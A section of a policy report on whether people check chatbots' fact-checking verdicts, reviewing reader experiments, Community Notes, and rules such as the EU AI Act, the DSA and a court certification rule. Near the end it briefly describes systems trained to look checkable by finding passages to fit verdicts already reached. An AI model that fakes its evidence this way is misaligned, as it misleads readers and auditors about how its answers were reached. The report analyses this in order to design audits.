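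Ratings on posts that people had asked Grok about give a more direct reason to doubt that raters check carefully. Wack and Warren found that notes calling a post misleading received 54.7% "Helpful" ratings when Grok had judged the post false, and 47.8% when it had judged the post true. If raters were checking carefully and Grok were usually right, the gap should be much larger. But Grok may have been wrong about many of these posts, and a high raw share of "Helpful" ratings isn't enough to get a note displayed.

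*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used language models to re-examine notes on health. The models' verdicts differed from raters' "Helpful" verdicts on relevance in 11.7% of cases and on correctness in 14.0%. The researchers studied 89 notes that seemed relevant but incorrect. Some made claims that their sources did not support, and others misread the source or drew too broad a conclusion from it. A rater could have found these errors by opening the link. The models could also be wrong, and notes did better in a study cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

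Human review also protects less if the people involved rely on the same AI. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to Grok. *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*, a developer's comparison, says that the eight AI writers Indicator identified all use one version of Grok. If a rater asks Grok whether a note written with Grok is correct, a mistake could pass human review without anyone checking it independently.

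## Whether readers check verdicts and whether it helps them

Unlike the volunteers who rate Community Notes, someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour has not taken on the job of judging the answer. Quelle and Bovet's case for verifiable verdicts depends on what that person does with the sources and reasoning. Several experiments have since examined this, and their results differ a great deal, partly because some showed readers the evidence and others only linked to it.

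### Evidence one click away

The most encouraging result comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which tested 208 English-speaking non-experts recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims taken from fact-checking websites, along with a language model's verdict of true or false on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. Two boxes on the same screen opened the documents on which the model had based its verdict. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

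Half the verdicts were wrong by design. One group of participants also read an explanation of the verdict that referred to the documents. Another group read an explanation of the model's certainty, which might point out that a passage in one document contradicted the claim. The third group read only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They used the model's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to this. People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the certainty, and 35.5% with neither. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed differences this small.

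Explanations reduced how much people read. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Some participants seem to have treated the explanation as a summary and stopped there. Others used the documents to check it, and one wrote that reading the explanations had exposed errors in the AI's logic.

The experiment had no group without access to the documents, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 73.4% and 35.7% came from reading them. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen, but they also said they used their own knowledge in about a fifth.

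The setting also encouraged checking far more than ordinary life does. The researchers paid people to evaluate verdicts, gave them nothing else to do, and made the system wrong half the time. In early trials, participants judged whether the claims were true and focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added the time limit.

The researchers also removed the names of the sources, so that participants' opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results, and told everyone that the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants therefore didn't have to decide whether to believe a page, which is one of the hardest parts of checking a citation. Many disliked not having the source names, and some tried to guess where a document came from. Several trusted documents more when they contained statistics, but anyone who plants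 a false page can include statistics too.

Even these attentive readers rejected many correct verdicts. Suppose a system gives 1,000 verdicts and 900 are right. At the rates in this experiment, readers would use 661 of the right verdicts and 36 of the wrong ones. The error rate among the verdicts they used would fall from 10% to about 5%, but they would have rejected 239 right verdicts to avoid 64 wrong ones. Outside the experiment, readers of a system that is usually right would probably check less, and so reject fewer verdicts, both right and wrong.

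### When the evidence is behind a link

Most chatbots give links rather than documents. Warren and colleagues report that 10–28% of people opened links in earlier experiments, but the 28% is a share of answers, not people. It comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which participants opened at least one link for 22–28% of the answers that had links, depending on the type of answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time.

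Kim and colleagues asked participants eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary AI called Theta answered each one, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

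| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone improved decisions in both columns. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. The last row is closest to what a chatbot normally provides. In that condition, people followed wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

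When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. They still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, even though the links led to real, relevant pages that generally contained accurate information. The people who opened links may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case the pages account for only part of the gap.

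In a preliminary study by the same team, sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud for the researchers. Their rate of opening sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Having to explain themselves to a researcher probably gave them a strong reason to look at sources.

People rarely open the links in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that the records covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits, according to the Pew passage quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with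 a summary and 15% of visits without one.

The Decoder's headline reports this as 1% of users, but the figure would be the same if every user clicked once in a hundred searches. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, need no checking. The figures are also more than a year and a half old, and Google has changed its summaries since. Still, 1% is so far below the rates in the experiments that participants' willingness to check in a study is very weak evidence of what they do at home.

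### People who always check and people who never do

The small number of clicks on links could understate how much people check, because they can also run their own searches. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured checking with a browser extension that recorded the pages people visited. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and all six included working links. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot.

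Most participants consulted pages other than AI tools either on all six questions (82 people) or on none (63 people). The chatbot had linked to only 1% of these pages. The search button made it especially easy to look elsewhere, but this result is still a problem for the argument that citations let readers verify a verdict, because the people who wanted to verify the answers mostly ignored the citations and looked for other pages.

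| Experiment or records | Where the evidence was | How much people looked |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Documents on the same screen | 64% of people opened all of them |
| Kim and colleagues | Three links under the answer | 15% of people opened a link every time, and 61% never did |
| Yazan and colleagues | Links in the answer and a search button | 41% of people consulted non-AI pages every time, and 32% never did |
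| Pew Research Center | Links in Google's AI summaries | People clicked one in 1% of visits |

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Whether they did so depended on how much they trusted chatbots in general and, to a lesser extent, on how hard they thought the question was for a chatbot. If people can't sense which answers are wrong, they have to check nearly all of them to catch the errors, which uses up much of the time a chatbot saves.

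Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate, partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with confusing search results and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which is not a country. People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate overall, but the difference was significant only when the first chatbot was right.

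Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, help explain why people skip checks. They observed 16 academics using language models for research tasks they had already planned. Nine said they didn't trust the models but used them because they were useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. Waiting is sensible for a researcher with a draft to finish, but someone who reads a verdict about a politician may never need to check it.

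The academics were more likely to check when an answer conflicted with something they knew. When a model summarised a paper they had already read, they checked selected points. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although they were less likely to notice mistakes there. A check that turned up no serious error could also make them less careful. One participant looked up a quotation, found that it was roughly right, and didn't check the next two.

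Those who did check ran into obstacles. One got invented references in perfect academic format. Others followed links to missing or unrelated pages. Searching a source for the model's exact words often failed because the model had paraphrased. Neither of the two participants who used Gemini tried its feature for double-checking an answer. The participants had professional training in evaluating sources, so most readers would probably find checking harder.

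### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Readers who won't open sources may still read the reasons given for a verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether this helps. Eighty people judged 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements about Wikipedia articles. One group of 16 people saw only the claims, and four other groups of 16 each had a different kind of help.

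ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages per claim and explained whether the claim was true. It was right on 78% of claims. The table splits readers' accuracy by whether ChatGPT judged the claim correctly, including for the groups that never saw its judgment.

| What readers saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
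| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, readers judged claims less accurately than they would have by chance. Many said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted from the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Readers who avoided the error had mostly noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it.

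Readers who saw explanations were still right 74% of the time on average, compared with 73% for those who read the passages, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so readers would have scored higher by copying every one. They scored lower because they overruled ChatGPT too often when it was right and not often enough when it was wrong.

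The comparison between explanations and passages changes as models improve. If *q* is the share of claims that the model gets right, explanations give readers a higher average accuracy than passages when

0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q), which gives q > 0.70.

At a model accuracy of 95%, readers would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. On the claims the model gets wrong, however, readers would also be wrong 65% of the time with explanations and 46% with passages. Explanations therefore give higher average accuracy, but passages may be the better choice where a wrong verdict does much more harm than a right one does good. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people, and future models will get different claims wrong.

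Later work by Kim and colleagues supports the warning about explanations. With a newer model, people showed the same tendency to follow explained answers, though they noticed some contradictions. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the one about South America, the answer to the two-thirds question was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, about half. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

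Warren and colleagues, however, found no significant increase in overreliance from explanations. Their explanations pointed to particular passages in documents, which most participants then opened, whereas Theta's didn't show how the linked pages supported the answer. That could explain the difference. But when Si and colleagues showed one group the passages alongside an explanation that cited them, those readers still did worse on ChatGPT's errors (43%) than readers who saw only the passages (54%). That gap was not statistically significant, so the two studies may not conflict.

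### Friendly and partisan chatbots

The tone of an answer can affect whether people believe it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, gave 477 people a health assistant that always supplied false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible. One of the false statements was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

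Yazan and colleagues found something similar with a smaller change. They had a model rewrite the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly goodbye. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the answers were written this way, but the style didn't change how often participants checked.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with the optional button used it, and that trust fell only among people who clicked. The warning icon wasn't enough on its own, which suggests that the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough either.

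The experiment can't show that the button made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because every answer was wrong. A button that made people suspicious of everything would have produced the same result. The button also moves the checking from the reader to software, so its value depends on how often that software is right. Automatic checkers still miss a fair share of unsupported statements, and readers might find an error more persuasive once it has passed such a check.

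In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether political loyalty protects some readers by leading them to dismiss a chatbot from the other side. They recruited 705 Americans and built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and presented a left-leaning view, and the other did the same on the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one.

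The chatbots gave a verdict first, nearly always with citations, and a panel listed their searches. Their verdicts were correct for 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
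| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. This happened even though citations and search steps were shown. Showing them may have reduced the effect, but there was no group without them for comparison. Wrong verdicts on false headlines were somewhat less persuasive, raising trust by less than correct verdicts lowered it.

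People moved towards the verdict even when the chatbot seemed to lean the other way politically. The mismatch mattered only for true headlines that were themselves politically distant from the reader. A chatbot that is right can therefore reach people who would ignore a partisan source, but disagreeing with a chatbot's politics offers little protection from its errors. Given the choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

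### What to put beside a verdict

Links are the easiest design to build and the one readers use least. They are still necessary because a reader who doubts a quotation must be able to find its context. But a developer who provides only links is relying on readers to follow them, a step people almost always skip in ordinary searching.

Showing the relevant passage beside the verdict removes most of that effort, and Warren and colleagues' results suggest that people will read it. A program has to copy the passage directly from the source, because Si and colleagues' readers trusted explanations that contained quotations even when the quotations were wrong. A short extract can also mislead by leaving out the next sentence. Warren and colleagues warn that selective evidence could be highly persuasive, particularly when the full document is too long for readers to notice what is missing. Kim and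 colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that readers see the evidence before the argument, a change that would be easy to test.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing readers arguments for both sides of a claim reduced their overreliance on ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's single explanation would have been wrong, readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56%, but when it would have been right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. On those figures, showing both sides improves average accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time.

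A model can invent an argument for the wrong side. One false claim said that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against it correctly put him fifth, while the argument for it simply asserted that he was third. A reader who couldn't look up the ranking had to choose between two confident paragraphs. Real passages for and against a claim would be safer than arguments written by a model. If the model could find no passage for one side, the reader would learn something from that absence.

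Two-sided answers may also affect how credible a chatbot seems. In *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, Ou, Ho and Wijaya found that people considered two-sided corrections more credible from a chatbot presented as an expert than from one that wasn't. But a correction that seems credible isn't necessarily accurate, and a label claiming expertise is easy to add.

Stating a model's uncertainty helps readers only if it indicates how likely the verdict is to be wrong. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used verdicts 62.6% of the time when the model's certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones, so participants were responding to a number that could not help them distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants had mixed views of the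 written explanations of uncertainty, and one called some of them "very contradictory and confused".

An earlier experiment on medical questions, discussed by both Warren and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues, found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on AI answers, but participants with AI answers were still less accurate overall than those without. Refusing to decide can also affect readers' trust. In two experiments by He and colleagues, when chatbots called a headline unverifiable, trust in false headlines fell both times, but trust in true ones fell by 0.63 in the first experiment and rose by 0.19 in the second.

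No experiment has compared all four designs on the same claims, so any ranking is tentative. The best-supported choice seems to be showing a passage copied from the source on the same screen as the verdict, with the source's name and date and a link to the rest, though none of these studies tested exactly that combination. The source's name could help readers reject a propaganda site, or it could lead them to trust a familiar outlet without reading the passage.

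### Whether a few careful readers can protect the rest

It might not matter that most people don't check verdicts, as long as someone does and tells the others. Few people read the sources of an encyclopedia article, but one reader who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether this works for chatbots' verdicts.

Suppose each reader has a probability *d* of catching an error, independently of the others. If *n* people read the same wrong verdict, the probability that at least one of them catches it is

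1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If 1% of readers open a source, as in Pew's records, and 37% of those get the right answer, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, *d* is roughly 0.37%. The chance that somebody catches the error is then about 98% for a verdict with 1,000 readers, about 15% for one with 44 readers (the number of times X displayed the median Grok reply in the spring of 2025), and 0.37% for an answer in a private chat. These figures are only illustrative, and the formula overestimates the chance of catching errors that are hard for everyone to spot, such as those backed by planted pages. But they suggest that careful readers could protect the audience of a popular public post and do almost nothing for people who ask in private.

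For an error to be corrected, a reader who notices it needs somewhere to report it, and somebody has to decide whether the report is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts, readers set aside 239 right ones and 64 wrong ones. If each of those decisions became a complaint, nearly four in five complaints would be about a correct verdict. Choosing to "do more research" is milder than complaining, so the real proportion might be lower, but a system that changed its verdict after every objection would still overturn many correct verdicts, and an organised group could easily exploit it. Reports would be more useful if they had to include the passage that contradicts the verdict, because a reviewer could then check them quickly.

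The correction then has to reach people who have already read the mistake as well as those who ask later. Community Notes on X do part of this, but they don't always correct Grok. It cited the note on the fake airport video but still repeated its own error about the fire in Tehran. Notes also come late, so people who have stopped reading by then won't see them.

Regularly using a chatbot to check facts may also weaken readers' own ability to judge claims, which they need when the chatbot is wrong. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month while they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real, partly with an AI's help. They did 21% better on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The group was small, and boredom could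 explain some of the decline.

Public correction of an error in private chats would have to start with the company, because people who get the same wrong answer can't see one another's conversations, and a reader who finds the mistake can warn only friends. The company has the records to identify those conversations and could send a correction to everyone who received the error, much as a newspaper does for its readers.

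## Rules that would require sources and reasoning

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, sets standards for organisations that check claims. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, it requires them to correct mistakes openly and try to ensure that people who saw the original see the correction. A rule for chatbots could copy this requirement, though it might also include several others.

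A disclosure duty would require a company to show the basis for each verdict, including the sources, the passages used and the reasons, along with the date, the model version and any doubts. A performance duty would require its system to reach a certain accuracy in tests run by outsiders. A responsibility duty would require a person or company to answer for the verdict by approving it before publication, correcting it afterwards or paying for the harm it did.

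A company could meet one of these duties and fail the others. For example, its chatbot could give full sources for a wrong verdict, or be right 99% of the time without showing why. Quelle and Bovet argue for disclosure.

### The fact-checkers' code

The IFCN's code comes closest to a finished disclosure rule. Its signatories must identify the source of all significant evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. They must use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and verify each key element of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. They must also present the relevant evidence on both sides and disclose any interests that could affect what a source says. Independent assessors check each applicant's work against 31 criteria.

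These criteria would rule out several of the chatbot answers described earlier, including the unsourced answer about the payment to Iran and the beer verdict, which ignored half of the claim. A signatory that cited the three Russian government pages Gemini used about Vladimir Putin would have had to mention the government's interest in the subject. IFCN's *Code of Principles* gives a reason for this strictness: "unsourced or biased fact-checking can increase distrust in the media and experts".

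The code is voluntary, and only legally registered organisations set up for fact-checking can sign it, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's verdict unless a signatory publishes that verdict as its own. Some of the criteria would make little sense for a chatbot. For example, signatories choose claims mainly by their reach and importance, while a chatbot's users choose which claims it checks. The criteria on sources would be much easier to apply to one.

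A platform could adopt similar criteria without waiting for a law. X already requires AI programs that write Community Notes to provide working links, but it evidently doesn't apply that rule to its own chatbot, since most of Grok's answers cite no source.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the act's duties for high-risk systems. But the transparency duties in Article 50 of the act began to apply on 2 August.

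The European Commission's *Article 50* currently requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. AI-generated text must also carry a mark that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The article does not require the text to be accurate or to name a source.

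Whether the duty to label public-interest text covers a chatbot's verdict depends on where the verdict appears. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) count text as published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Grok's public replies on X probably qualify, but a private answer from ChatGPT probably doesn't, since the draft guidelines excluded private messages, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. A label on Grok's replies would add very little, because readers can already see that they come from a chatbot. It would be more useful on a news article that copied Grok's verdict without attribution.

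Publishers don't need the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, not just correct the spelling. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* adds that the review must include fact-checking, that automated checks don't count, and that the public must be able to identify who is responsible. A support checker such as GauntletScore therefore couldn't earn the exemption. The volunteers who rate Community Notes probably couldn't either, because they need no expertise and none of them is legally responsible for the note.

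Under the exemption, an editor who properly reviews an AI-written verdict and takes responsibility for it may publish it without a label. Article 50 doesn't require sources whether or not the verdict is labelled. This doesn't give readers the means to verify the verdict, though it may be reasonable for a newspaper with a reputation to protect. The guidelines are non-binding, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, but Article 50 itself is law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

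### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, also covers private answers. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the act, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

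Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list what OpenAI must now do for that function: assess and reduce its risks, undergo independent audits, provide access to data, and publish transparency reports. The risks covered by the act include negative effects on elections and public health, so frequent wrong answers about voting deadlines could well belong in OpenAI's assessment.

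None of this gives a user the right to a source for a particular verdict. OpenAI could reduce the risk of wrong verdicts by always showing the passages used, but it could also choose another measure. The act suggests prominent markings for realistic but false images, audio and video, as the European Commission notes, but it doesn't suggest them for false sentences.

The designation could also leave out the verdicts that are hardest to check. If the duties cover only ChatGPT's search function, they may not apply to answers it gives from stored knowledge, which have no retrieved source. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the open questions to be settled only as the Commission supervises the company.

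### Accuracy as a duty

Two Dutch regulators, one for data protection and one for consumers and markets, have proposed something closer to a performance duty. Robinson (2026), in *Dutch regulators draft chatbot guidance*, reports that their draft of 30 November covers chatbots that businesses and government bodies use with customers and citizens. Under the draft, the chatbots should give correct information, and the organisations should test them regularly and have staff available when a chatbot can't help. The public can comment until 11 January 2027.

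The guidance would apply to a city council's chatbot that answers questions about where to vote, but not to a general chatbot's verdict on a rumour. Its five principles do not include citing sources. This omission matters less than usual for questions about a council's own services, because the council is the source and can correct the answer itself.

Full Fact reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for new global standards and principles for AI regulation, a much broader aim than requiring sources for verdicts. Full Fact itself wants independent auditors to have access to AI companies' systems.

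### A court's rule on AI-prepared filings

American courts already require legal filings to cite their sources, which makes them a useful comparison. Lawyers have still submitted AI-written filings that cited nonexistent cases. Hobbs and Hinson cite a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that listed 2,292 cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect material by November 2026. In one of them, eight of the nine citations that a law firm's AI tool produced were fictitious.

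In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, proposed a rule on filings prepared with AI. It published its final rules on 20 November, to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Tenth Circuit, *FRAP and Local Rules*). According to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations in such filings. If they break the rule, the court can remove the document, treat the affected issue as waived, dismiss the appeal or impose financial penalties.

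The court's clerk acknowledged that lawyers were already supposed to check their filings but said that violations kept occurring, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Reuters. The court had also punished misuse of AI without a special rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a discrimination claim and, as an alternative ground, dismissed the appeal because the claimant had misused generative AI. The certificate mainly adds a requirement that somebody state that they have checked the filing.

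Other courts have found such certificates hard to agree on. The Fifth Circuit's earlier proposal, reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, would have required human review of all AI-generated text, including the legal analysis. InternetUA reports that the court dropped it after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. A wider effort to write rules for the federal courts has stalled over the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, one judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires every filing to include a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing, whether or not anyone used AI.

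In court, a requirement to cite sources didn't stop people from submitting invented ones, but it did allow judges and opposing lawyers to discover them. A chatbot's user has no opponent with a reason to look up every source, and nobody who could sign for each answer. The company could still certify, for instance, that its program copied every quotation from a page that loaded successfully. This would cover roughly what the Tenth Circuit wants a person to verify, that the authorities exist and the quotations are right, but it wouldn't establish that the verdict was correct.

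### A record for one verdict

A disclosure rule has to define "verdict", because almost any factual answer could settle somebody's doubt. A workable rule could apply when a user submits a claim and the system labels it true, false or something in between. That rule would not cover the question "Who owns Miller Brewing?", although the answer might help someone judge Paul Ryan's statement. A definition broad enough to include that question would also include millions of requests for recipes and opening hours.

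The record below concerns the claim that a council closed its library to pay for a car park, the example used earlier to explain citation precision. The claim and all the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a reader could test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "They shut the library to pay for the car park", from a post of 2 June | Whether the wording matches the post |
| Verdict and date | False, 3 June, 14:10 | Whether new evidence has appeared since |
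| System | Name and version of the model, and the search engine used | How that version did in independent tests |
| Searches | "library closure council savings" and "car park funding council minutes" | Whether they bring up the same pages, and what the system failed to search for |
| Evidence against the claim | Council minutes, 12 May: "The regional transport grant will cover the full cost of building the car park." Link and saved copy | Whether the passage is there, and what comes before and after it |
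| Evidence for the claim | Local newspaper, 9 March: "Closing the library will save £180,000 a year." Link and saved copy | Whether the article mentions what the savings are for |
| Sources' interests | The minutes are the council's own account | Whether the body that awarded the grant confirms it |
| Reasons | The closure saves money, but the grant pays for the car park | Whether the conclusion follows from the passages |
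| Doubts | The council has not published final accounts, so the cost may exceed the grant | Whether the accounts have come out |
| Responsibility | Company's name, no human review, a link for reporting errors, no corrections so far | Whether the company answers a report and records any correction |

A careful reader might notice that the grant covers building the car park but perhaps not running it, and could ask the council who pays for that. Someone who saw only the word "False" could not find this weakness. The screen could show the verdict, the two passages and the doubts first, with the rest of the record one click away.

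The reasons are the hardest entry to test because readers can't tell whether the model used them to reach its verdict, even if they can judge whether the reasons are sound. Readers also can't tell whether the list of searches is complete, so an outside auditor should be able to compare it with the company's logs.

Some commercial products already provide parts of such a record. Hobbs and Hinson report that in normal use GauntletScore produces a downloadable report with a verdict level, a short reason and the sources consulted for each claim. For each source, the report includes the passage relied on and whether it supports or contradicts the claim. It also marks readings that a second model did not confirm. They didn't use these reports in their benchmark test, so its results don't show whether the reports help anyone find errors. The "System" entry above would require their company to name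 its models, which it doesn't do now.

### Objections to a mandate

Requiring citations could make wrong verdicts more persuasive. In the experiments with readers, links alone reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations often increased it. A rule that required only "sources and reasons" could backfire by encouraging companies to write longer explanations. This risk is a good reason to require copied passages and stated gaps, and to test the display on readers before making it compulsory. It doesn't justify hiding the sources, because people who check verdicts would have much less to work with.

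A company might also use disclosure to shift blame. If a voter missed a deadline because of a wrong answer, the company could reply that the correct date was on the linked page. A mandate should state that publishing a record doesn't excuse an error. It should also give journalists and researchers access to large numbers of records, because some patterns of error show up only across many verdicts.

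Storing search queries and passages should be fairly cheap, because the program already handles them, but human approval would cost much more. Reviewing each request that Renault and colleagues counted on X for five minutes would have taken about 130,000 hours, or roughly 110 people working full-time for the eight months of their count. X could afford that, but five minutes is too short for a difficult claim. At three hours per request, the work would have required about 3,900 people, and most answers would have arrived long after the user had stopped waiting. Human approval therefore makes more sense for a small number of verdicts with serious consequences, such as those a platform uses to remove posts.

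Some evidence can't be published. The IFCN's code lets signatories withhold details that would endanger a source, provided they give as much as they safely can. A chatbot that searches the public web will rarely have that problem, but it may rely on paywalled articles, deleted posts or documents a user uploaded privately. It could quote a short passage from a paywalled article. It is harder to decide whether to publish a saved copy of a deleted post, because the copy could expose someone who had good reason to delete it. When a system can't show the decisive evidence, it should note this in the record and give a more cautious verdict.

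An American court might treat compulsory disclosure as compelled speech, and people elsewhere could also reasonably worry about a state that regulates fact-checking. The worry is much more serious for a performance duty than for a disclosure rule. A disclosure rule leaves a company free to call a minister's statement false as long as it shows why. If the government also decided the correct answers for an accuracy test, it could punish the company for the same verdict. The IFCN refuses signatory status to organisations whose editorial work a state, party or politician controls, and a law could apply the same condition to whoever runs the tests.

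A disclosure mandate without independent audits would be fairly easy to game. Companies could train their systems to look checkable, for instance by having the model find a passage to fit a verdict it had already reached from stored knowledge. Readers can't detect this, but an auditor with access to the system could, using a deletion test like Deng and colleagues'. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there is now broad agreement that companies should submit to independent auditors with this access.

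### Benchmarks and liability as alternatives

An independent benchmark can protect people who never open a source. If a trustworthy organisation finds that one chatbot is wrong twice as often as another, users, newsrooms and schools can choose the more accurate one without checking anything themselves. Testers can also compare accuracy across languages and subjects, and measure how often a system calls true claims false, which no single record can show.

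But a convincing benchmark needs many claims. If a system's true error rate is *e*, the probability that it gets all of *n* randomly chosen claims right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A system that was wrong almost 13% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score on Full Fact's 22-question benchmark. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers would need 299 claims and no errors. The claims would have to be new and have answers that experts agree on, or the test would partly measure leaked fact-checks and disputed labels.

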